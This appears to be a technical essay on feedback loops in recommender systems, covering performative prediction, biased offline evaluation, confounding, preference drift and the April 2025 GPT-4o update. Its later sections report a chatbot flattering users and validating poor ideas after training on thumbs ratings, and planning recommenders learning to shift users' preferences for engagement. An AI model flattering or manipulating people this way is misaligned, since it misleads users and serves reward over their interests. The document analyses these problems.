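Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence the outcomes they predict. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that people produce while that model is in use. In ordinary statistics the distribution stays the same whatever model the analyst chooses. Here it depends on $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an observation $z$, a model is stable when

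$$\theta_{S}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In words, no other model fits the data from $\theta_S$ better than $\theta_S$ does, so retraining changes nothing. A model is optimal when

$$\theta_{O}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

so that it has the lowest loss on the data that it causes itself. The second formula takes into account that a different model would have produced different data, which retraining ignores.

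Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The theorem needs three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move: changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by the average distance that outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Retraining on unlimited data then converges if

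$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error $\gamma=\beta$, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$.

Suppose a service estimates the share of visitors who will play a certain film, and gives the film a more prominent place when the estimate is higher. Half the visitors would play it without any promotion. With an estimate of $\theta$, the observed share is $0.5+0.4\,\theta$, so $\varepsilon=0.4$ and the condition holds. If the service begins with the correct estimate of 0.5, it observes 0.7 and adopts that as its new estimate. It then observes 0.78, then 0.812, then 0.825. The remaining gap shrinks by 60% each time, and the estimate settles where

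$$\theta=0.5+0.4\,\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{0.5}{0.6}\approx 0.83.$$

At that point, the service predicts that 83% of visitors will play the film, and 83% do. A test on fresh data from the site would find no error. The estimate is accurate under the current promotion, but only 50% of visitors would play the film without it.

The optimal point can be even further from 0.5. Each visitor either plays the film or doesn't, and their choices are easier to predict when nearly all of them do the same thing. At the stable point, the mean squared error is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14. If the service raises its estimate to 1, 90% of visitors play the film and the mean squared error falls to 0.10, the lowest for any estimate between 0 and 1. The service reduces its error by promoting the film harder, which makes visitors more predictable, not by learning more about them.

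The early rounds are enough to recover the original 50%. An estimate of 0.5 led to a share of 0.7, and an estimate of 0.7 led to 0.78, so a line through the two points has a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0.5. This assumes that nothing else, such as the season or the mix of visitors, changed between the rounds. Once the estimate has settled, new data only repeat the same point. They would look the same if 83% of visitors wanted the film and promotion had no effect.

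### Comparing algorithms on old logs

Companies often test a new recommendation algorithm on logs from the old one before they start using it. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour algorithms similar to the one that produced the logs. For example, researchers often compare recommenders on the public MovieLens ratings. MovieLens users found many of their films through a recommender that relied on similarities between users' ratings, so methods of that kind are likely to do well on the data.

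Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a handful of items can decide the result of such a comparison. On held-out MovieLens ratings, they tested Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to rank items a user has reacted to above other items, and weighted matrix factorisation, which Hu and colleagues used for television viewing. The table shows discounted cumulative gain, scaled to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

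| Test ratings | Share of ratings | BPR | Weighted matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| Four most-rated films | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| All other films | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |

BPR scores higher overall because of four of the 3,449 films. If these films counted in proportion to their share of the ratings, the overall scores would be about 0.34 for BPR and 0.35 for the other method. They count for more in the ordinary test, probably because the score depends most on the top of each user's list, where BPR tends to put popular films.

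The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when an analyst combines the groups. In their medical example, one kidney stone treatment had a higher success rate for both small and large stones but a lower rate overall, because doctors used it more often for difficult cases. The film example is a little different because each method does better in one group. Which method is better overall depends on how much weight the four films deserve, and the MovieLens ratings aren't enough to determine that. The films may have many ratings because the site promoted them or because people wanted to see them.

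Ratings of randomly chosen items are a better standard. On the LaunchCast songs, BPR scored higher than ordinary matrix factorisation on volunteered ratings (0.270 to 0.266) but lower on the random songs (0.169 to 0.172). Five songs out of 1,000 accounted for the reversal. The researchers then ranked 104 models with each kind of test and compared the rankings with those from random items.

| Test | Pairs of models in the right order: songs | Coats |
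|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out ratings | 81% | 60% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 82% | 61% |
| Two groups, weighted by share of ratings | 86% | 64% |
| Without the most-rated items | 86% | 75% |

These percentages are converted from the published rank correlations and ignore ties. Inverse propensity weighting barely helped, and its advantage over the ordinary test was not statistically significant. Jadidinejad and colleagues had to guess the propensities from each item's number of ratings, and assumed they were the same for every user. Their method, which scores popular and less popular items separately and then averages the two scores, uses the same guesses more cautiously. For coats, though, leaving out the five most-rated ones worked much better. The coat results are also weak evidence about recommenders, because the workers in that study chose coats for themselves in a mock shop.

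### How routine engineering misleads the next model

A company that runs its own recommender knows everything the recommender used to make each choice, so in principle it can separate the effect of an item from the effect of the kind of user who saw it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* how ordinary engineering decisions remove this advantage.

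Suppose a site has two adverts and equal numbers of daytime and evening visitors, with these click rates:

| | Evening | Daytime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Advert B | 9% | 4% | 6.5% |

A recommender that uses the time of day shows A in the evening and B in the daytime. Later, the engineers decide that the time of day isn't worth the extra complexity and train a simpler model without it on the same log. In that log, A has a click rate of 10% and B has 4%, because A appeared only in the evening. The new model therefore shows A to everyone and gets a click rate of 6%, when B would have got 6.5%.

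Time of day is a confounder here, since it affects both which advert people see and whether they click. To remove its influence, the engineers must estimate the click rate separately for each time of day and then average over all visitors. If $c$ is a click, $a$ the advert, $x_1$ the features that the new model keeps and $x_2$ those it drops, the formula is

$$P(c\mid do(a),x_1)=\sum_{x_2}P(c\mid a,x_1,x_2)\,P(x_2\mid x_1),$$

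where $do(a)$ means that the site chooses advert $a$ regardless of $x_2$. In the example, this gives the correct averages of 6% and 6.5%. But the engineers have to keep using the feature they wanted to drop, at least during training.

Merkov and colleagues simulated a similar sequence with ten possible recommendations. Each day's model learned only from the previous day's log. The click rate fell on the day after the engineers dropped a feature and recovered the next day, when the model learned from a log produced by the simpler model. A/B tests can prolong the problem. If a version with the extra feature and a version without it learn from a shared log, the simpler version keeps learning from the other's choices and does worse for as long as the test runs. Training each version on its own log prevents this but leaves each with less data.

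Dividing the work between teams can have the same effect. One team may predict whether people will click an advert while another predicts whether those who click will buy, and the teams may choose different features. The site then picks adverts using both sets of features, so each model lacks something that influenced its training data. Because sales are rarer than clicks, the sales team has a good statistical reason to use fewer features, so the problem can arise even when both teams follow normal practice.

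### Random recommendations

The simplest way to get data that don't depend on earlier recommendations is to make some recommendations at random. If there are $A$ items and the service randomises a share $\epsilon$ of its recommendations, the probability of recommending item $a$ is

$$\pi(a)=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf 1\{a\text{ is the current favourite}\}+\frac{\epsilon}{A}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the service with two series would show the neglected one to 5% of viewers. After 10,000 viewers, it would have about 500 reactions and could see that the neglected series was better. From then on, exploration would lower the share of viewers who liked what they saw only slightly, from 60% to 59.5%.

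Random recommendations provide little data about each item when the catalogue is large. If a service with 10,000 items randomises 1% of a million recommendations, each item gets about one. Most random items will also suit the user badly, as the LaunchCast survey found with songs. Krauth and colleagues reject fully random recommendations as a practical solution because the service would never act on what it learned from its users.

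Adding random recommendations to the log does not by itself correct a model trained on the whole log. If the site with two adverts randomises 10% of its choices, 95% of the visitors who see A are still evening visitors. The overall click rates in the log are 9.6% for A and 4.25% for B, so the wrong advert still ranks first. The engineers have to train on the random choices alone, or give each click a weight that reflects how likely the site was to show that advert to that visitor.

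The way the random group is treated must also fit the question. To learn how many people would play the film without promotion, the service in the earlier example would have to withhold promotion from some visitors. It could not learn this by choosing at random which film to promote.

### Off-policy correction at YouTube

Off-policy correction uses one recommender's log to train or evaluate another. It works like inverse propensity weighting, except that the new recommender's probability goes on top of the fraction. If $\beta(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the old recommender showed item $a$ in situation $x$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability for the new one, and $r$ is the recorded reward, such as viewing time, the new recommender's average reward is about

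$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

If the old recommender showed a documentary to 2% of similar users and the new one would show it to 10%, each logged view counts five times. If the old recommender never showed the documentary, the log has no views of it to weight.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used these ratios to train a YouTube recommender that chose from millions of videos. The logs came from several recommenders, some of which had not recorded their probabilities, so the researchers trained a model to estimate $\beta$ from the logs. They capped large weights and adjusted the method to account for users seeing several videos at once. They reported improvements in live experiments, which are stronger evidence than simulations, but the experiments measured users' activity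 on the site and not what users would have wanted without it.

The correction relies on the estimate of $\beta$, and leaving out a feature that an older recommender used causes the same confounding as dropping the time of day. Recommendations also affect what a user does next, so an exact correction would multiply the ratios for the whole sequence. Ten recommendations with a ratio of 2 each would give a weight of 1,024. The YouTube method uses only the ratio for the current recommendation, which keeps the weights manageable but makes the correction approximate.

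### Causal adjustment

Krauth and colleagues propose a correction for repeated retraining. Services usually pool the data from all rounds as if the rounds were independent, although each round's recommendations depend on earlier ratings. Krauth and colleagues argue that this biases the estimate of users' preferences. A correct model of ratings would avoid this bias if ratings are missing at random, as in the example of the two series. But real models are approximations, and one that learns mainly from heavily recommended items may fit other items poorly.

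Causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) estimates how users would rate items if recommendations did not depend on past ratings. In its causal model, earlier ratings affect later recommendations only through the recommender's current estimates of preference, so adjusting for those estimates is enough. The service does this by reweighting the observations in its training objective, using the probability of each recommendation given the data at that moment. It can calculate this probability because it made the recommendation.

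Unlike ordinary inverse propensity weighting, the method works even when a service recommends each item to a user at most once, so the probability of recommending it again is zero. In simulations, it predicted better than earlier corrections and reduced the similarity between users' recommendations where the loop had increased it. Krauth and colleagues did not test it on a live service. Their causal model assumes that users' true preferences stay the same from round to round, so it doesn't cover recommendations that change what people like.

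### Recovering tastes from one snapshot

All these remedies need random choices or a record of what the recommender did. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover users' original tastes from a single table of ratings, without knowing when they rated items or what the site had recommended.

They make five assumptions. The recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, with similarity calculated from the ratings. Nobody knows which suggestions each user followed, so they use a probability instead. The recommender leaves each user's average rating and the spread of each item's ratings roughly unchanged. Its influence through longer chains of recommendations shrinks as powers of a single number $\alpha$. Finally, the total influence is small enough that the sum of these effects is finite.

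The method then breaks the table into patterns of taste, such as a division between fans of action films and fans of romances, and gives each pattern a strength $\sigma$. Under the assumptions, the feedback loop keeps the patterns but changes their strengths:

$$\sigma_{obs}=\sigma_{true}\left(1+\alpha\sigma_{true}^2+\alpha^2\sigma_{true}^4+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma_{true}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{true}^2}.$$

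With $\alpha=1$, a pattern of strength 0.5 grows to 0.67 and one of strength 0.9 grows to 4.7, so the loop exaggerates the dominant pattern most. Solving the equation for $\sigma_{true}$ reverses the change:

$$\sigma_{true}=-\frac{1}{2\alpha\sigma_{obs}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{obs}^2}+\frac1\alpha}.$$

In a simulation with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method was good at identifying which ratings came from recommendations. In real data, Sinha and colleagues found signs of a recommender's influence in 4% to 5% of ratings from Jester (a collection of joke ratings with no recommender), 27% from Netflix and 28% to 38% from three MovieLens datasets. The method can thus distinguish Jester from sites with recommenders. They take the lower figure for Netflix than for MovieLens as a sign that Netflix's recommender matched users' tastes better, but it could also mean that fewer Netflix customers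 followed recommendations.

They also compared two sets of data from Music Lab, which scored 11% and 15%. They describe the first as having no download counts. But the sets' 7,149 and 7,192 participants add up to the 14,341 people in Salganik and colleagues' two experiments, both of which showed counts to some participants. The higher score therefore probably reflects the second experiment's ranked list, not the presence of counts.

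None of these datasets contains the users' original tastes, so the tests can't show whether the recovered ratings are right. The answer also depends on $\alpha$, which can't be determined from a single snapshot. An observed strength of 0.67 could come from a true strength of 0.5 with $\alpha=1$, from 0.64 with $\alpha=0.1$, or from 0.67 with no recommender at all. Sinha and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for all the real datasets because it made the recommender's effects easiest to see.

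## Recommenders that change what their users want

When a listener acquires a taste for ambient music from her music service, her ratings of that music accurately reflect what she now likes. Random recommendations and propensity weights can help the service estimate her current taste, but they can't determine whether to judge its recommendations by that taste or by her earlier one. Much of the work on performative prediction assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but a person's tastes can depend on everything they have seen so far.

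### A preference vector that drifts

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use the vectors of matrix factorisation but let the user's vector move. The preference vector $p_t$ and the item vector $q_t$ both have length 1, so their inner product, the user's affinity for the item, lies between −1 and 1. After each recommendation,

$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q_t)\,q_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert\tilde p_{t+1}\rVert},$$

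where $\eta$ sets how easily the user's taste moves. If she likes the item, her vector turns towards it. If she dislikes it, her vector turns away.

When the service recommends the same item $q$ every time, her affinity for it follows

$$\frac{1}{(p_t^{\top}q)^2}-1=\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{(p_0^{\top}q)^2}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the affinity approaches 1 if it began above zero and −1 if it began below. With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting affinity of 0.4, the bracketed term equals 5.25. After 17 recommendations the right-hand side is 0.21, so the affinity is 0.91.

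High ratings are therefore easy to get in this model. The service can choose anything the user slightly likes and repeat it until she loves it. If she starts with an affinity of 0.9 for one film and 0.4 for another, repeating either one eventually brings its rating close to 1, so the final rating is not evidence that the service chose well.

Dean and Morgenstern also consider a service that tries to keep preferences unchanged by mixing items. For example, if two items lie at equal angles on either side of the user's vector, alternating between them makes their sideways pulls roughly cancel. They prove that a suitable mix keeps preferences approximately constant if the catalogue is varied enough and the service knows the user's initial preferences. Usually the service has to learn those from her reactions to recommendations, and each recommendation also shifts her preferences. Dean and Morgenstern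 give conditions under which the service can still work out her initial preferences.

Like the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the model leaves out boredom, which works in the opposite direction.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed, although its recommendations change them. Under some conditions it still learns what users prefer. But the preferences users end up with depend on how much it explores, and a recommender that mostly repeats the items it currently rates highest can polarise its users. Exploration fills gaps in the data when tastes are fixed, but here it can also change the tastes the recommender is trying to learn.

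### Preference amplification at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a similar drift to a recommender that keeps learning. The recommender gives an item the score $s$ and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s)$. The true probability is

$$\pi=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s),\qquad r(s)\approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}.$$

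Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the user's susceptibility. The factor $\alpha$ is $1-\sigma(s)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s)$ for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $s=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the recommender predicts 62% and the true probability is 79%. When the recommender raises its estimate, the user's true preference rises further. The drift is weak at extreme scores, because people with firm opinions hardly change them.

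The researchers prove that the recommender's estimate never settles. If the items differ in enough ways, the expected update lengthens the user vector at every step, unless the vector starts at exactly zero. In simulations starting from real film and song ratings, the probability of liking an item moved towards 1 for items the user already liked and towards 0 for the others. Recommendations narrowed faster when the recommender concentrated on its highest-scoring items.

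Much of this follows from the assumption that true preferences always run ahead of the prediction. The researchers tried several values of $\gamma$ in their simulations but did not estimate $\gamma$ from people's behaviour.

They also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. Over a week, videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, had averaged more than 25% of what the users in the experiment saw. For about 37,000 of these users, the researchers multiplied the recommender's scores for such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the ordinary recommendations. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of the videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

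*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a benefit to users' experience. But the experiment measured engagement and did not test whether earlier recommendations had increased these users' interest in such videos, or whether that interest faded when they saw fewer. The users may have liked the more varied selection better, or been more willing to press "like" on videos without nudity.

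### Why planning ahead can reward manipulation

Drift is a side effect in these models, but a recommender that maximises engagement over many steps can get more engagement by causing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. The catalogue may contain more items that suit those preferences, or people who hold them may choose more predictably.

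Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between an item worth 1 to her and an item worth 0, and picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\beta)$. With her present tastes $\beta=1$, so she picks it 73% of the time and gets an average value of 0.73. With different tastes she would have $\beta=4$ and get 0.98. If changing her tastes takes three recommendations worth 0.4 each, the total over ten steps is 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.98 ≈ 8.1, compared with 7.3 if the recommender doesn't change her tastes. A recommender that maximizes only the value of the next step won't start, because 0.4 is less than 0.73. One trained with reinforcement learning adjusts its choices to increase total reward, so it may learn to change her tastes even though nobody programmed it to.

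Carroll and colleagues want services to estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it. Their method trains a neural network on logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose. The network outputs a probability distribution over a user's current preferences, and an assumed choice rule converts this into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network to make its predictions match the real choices.

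To test a new recommender, the service starts with a user's real history. The network estimates her preferences, the new recommender proposes a list, and the choice rule simulates what she picks. The service adds that pick to the history and repeats these steps. This works best if the logs come from many different recommenders, because the network has to predict reactions to lists unlike those in the logs.

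The researchers do not try to define a harmful shift. They name two "safe shifts" that they consider fairly harmless, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is whatever change would happen under random recommendations, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. During training, they reward the recommender for the sum

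$$\sum_t\mathbb E\left[x_t^{\top}u_t+x_t^{\top}u_0+x_t^{\top}u_t^{rnd}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the chosen item, $u_t$ the user's current preferences, $u_0$ her initial ones and $u_t^{rnd}$ those she would have had under random recommendations. The last two terms act as a penalty on engagement that depends on having changed her.

They tested this only on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the items that users chose over a simulated run.

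| Preferences used to value the items | Next step only | Planner | Next step only, with penalty | Planner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The planner without a penalty achieved the most engagement, but the items it recommended had a slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised that value to 6.21 and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. Even the recommender that looked only one step ahead shifted preferences noticeably, so banning planning would not prevent drift.

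These figures come from training and evaluation with the simulated users' true rules of behaviour, which a real service would not know. When the researchers instead used their learned model to train and evaluate the unpenalised planner, they estimated the sum of the three values at 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. The estimates still correctly ranked this planner below the penalised one, but greatly understated the difference.

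The researchers also made simulated users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a planner would benefit from shifting users toward those preferences. The results therefore show that a penalty can restrain such a planner, but not that commercial recommenders manipulate people in this way.

### Which preference should count

Suppose a user values genre A at 0.6 and genre B at 0.4. A service recommends B for several months, and she then values B at 0.9 and still values A at 0.6. Recommending B scores 0.4 per item by her earlier preferences, which is worse than recommending A, but 0.9 by her later preferences, which is better. Both measurements can be accurate, so more data won't resolve the disagreement.

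Scoring a service by its users' earlier preferences prevents it from getting credit for tastes it created. But this score also counts every acquired taste as a loss, including a love of opera that began with a good recommendation. A service that maximised it would try to stop users' tastes from changing, which Carroll and colleagues do not want either.

Judging a service by the user's later preferences is unreliable because the service helped to produce them, although they are the ones she has now and ignoring them seems disrespectful. A policy that changes tastes thoroughly enough will always pass this test. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, it could pass by steering the user's tastes toward almost any item she already mildly likes.

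A third candidate is what she would want on reflection. She might keep clicking on B but wish she had spent the months on something else. A survey can measure this preference more closely than clicks can. However, months of B may have changed her considered opinion too, so surveys taken before and after could differ, just as her clicks do.

The last candidate is the preference she would have developed without the system. Suppose similar people who never got the recommendations come to value B at 0.5 on average. The policy then scores 0.5 by this standard, and A is still better. A service can estimate this average by withholding recommendations from a random group, but it can't observe what this woman would have wanted.

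Estimating what a user would have wanted without the system requires defining what she would have seen instead, such as random items, the newest items or whatever her friends mentioned. If the catalogue is mostly comedy, random recommendations will expose her mostly to comedy. A taste she would have got from radio and advertising is also not obviously more her own than one she got from a recommender.

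Carroll and colleagues hedge by adding up several standards. In the example, A and B both average 0.6 when equal weight goes to the user's earlier preference, the later one and the one the user would have had without the system, so the choice between A and B depends on the weights.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking favoured with what users said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by the predicted chance that a user would reply, retweet, linger or react in another way. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from view, and the researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts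 the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked timeline also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and it left people feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. A company that measured preference by time spent would conclude that users wanted the ranking, including the political tweets they said they didn't want.

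The two measures were taken at about the same time, so the gap between them doesn't show that the ranking changed anyone's preferences. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them, and tweets from those accounts then appear in the chronological timeline.

The researchers built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had seen. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the ranked timeline. But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This is a problem for anyone who treats people's stated preferences as the standard for what they want on reflection, since people may sincerely want a timeline that reinforces their existing views. The pool of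 tweets was small, though, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents.

### Users who steer their recommendations

Some people choose their clicks to influence later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so nothing they did affected what played next. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

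People who thought likes and dislikes mattered gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so different musical tastes can't explain the gap.

In a separate comparison, a random half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. Participants may partly have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But those who expected recommendations also used the player's other buttons more, though nobody had told them that those buttons mattered. People told about listening time also gave fewer likes than people told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes.

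The researchers then asked participants how they behave on real platforms. During the experiment, one had liked a song they hated, because they wanted to hear more punk. Another avoids liking some songs so that similar ones don't fill their feed. The researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and about 47% were classified as describing this sort of behaviour. That figure is rough because the classifications varied widely over ten runs.

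Strategic clicks make preference change harder to detect. If a user starts clicking "like" on twice as many punk songs, she may have developed a taste for punk, or she may have learned that likes bring her more of it. Comparisons between recommenders have the same problem. A new algorithm might get more likes because users are unhappy with it and are working harder to correct it.

### Field experiments on lasting change

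Most field experiments on lasting change measure political attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about tastes in music or film. Several found no effect. According to Milli and colleagues, a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other political side. That study measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after it began. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another experiment, in which Nyhan and colleagues showed users less content from like-minded sources and found no measurable change in attitudes. It also cites a field experiment by Levy (2021) in which news that reached users through an algorithm did change affective polarisation.

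A more recent experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests one reason for the null results. They randomly assigned active users of X (formerly Twitter) to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation or partisanship.

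Part of the explanation may be that users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after moving to the chronological feed. An experiment that turns an algorithm off could therefore find no change even if the algorithm had influenced people earlier. This might apply to the Facebook and Instagram experiment, which moved existing users to a chronological feed. But the platforms and years differ, and the X experiment found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction.

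Experiments of this kind also miss effects that work through other people. If ranking rewards angry posts and more people write them, users with a chronological feed will see them too.

Behaviour can also change for weeks without any change in taste. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Among randomly chosen users who got the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

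Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise in viewing to the recommender. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more related videos. On this account, the users were already interested. But the campaign could also have created some of the interest, which would fit the same rise in viewing. A platform could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random group of users. If those users still watched more celebrity videos afterwards than a control group offered the same selection, the recommender's update could not be the reason.

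## The April 2025 update of GPT-4o: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, lets users rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. It had trained the new version partly on these ratings. Within days OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered people. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Many of the ratings may have been sincere but still poor evidence that an answer had helped, like the thumbs-up from the student whose weak essay a chatbot praised.

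### From testing to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared in the week of the withdrawal, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

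OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The combined model did well on most checks before its release. Its results were generally good on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test things like mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new model preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

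The staff who tried the model by hand were less happy. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

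OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including answers that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

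OpenAI described the restored version, from March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### OpenAI's explanation

In the post of 2 May, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also wrote that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

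Other accounts attribute more of the problem to user ratings. OpenAI said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Neither post includes the weights of the signals, a description of the primary signal, the results of the A/B test or a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model. OpenAI also did not publish a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct evidence of its effect. It is unclear how new the use of thumbs was, because the first post describes these ratings as a regular part of training, while the second lists the reward signal based on them as an addition in this update.

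### How one reward signal weakens another

Developers often want answers to be correct, safe and popular at the same time, so during reinforcement learning they need to combine several scores. A simple way is a weighted sum. If $P(y)$ is the primary score of answer $y$ and $T(y)$ is its predicted thumbs score, then

$$R(y)=w_P\,P(y)+w_T\,T(y).$$

OpenAI has not published its formula, so the following numbers are invented. The primary weight $w_P$ is 1.

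| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with thumbs weight 1 | Total with thumbs weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 2.10 |

The candid answer scores 0.20 higher than the flattering answer on the primary signal and 0.15 lower on thumbs. With the primary weight kept at 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total score once $0.15\,w_T>0.20$, which requires a thumbs weight $w_T$ above about 1.33. The engineers never reduced the primary weight, but which answer scores higher depends only on the ratio of the two weights. At a thumbs weight of 1.33, the primary signal has 43% of the total weight, down from 100% before the engineers added thumbs.

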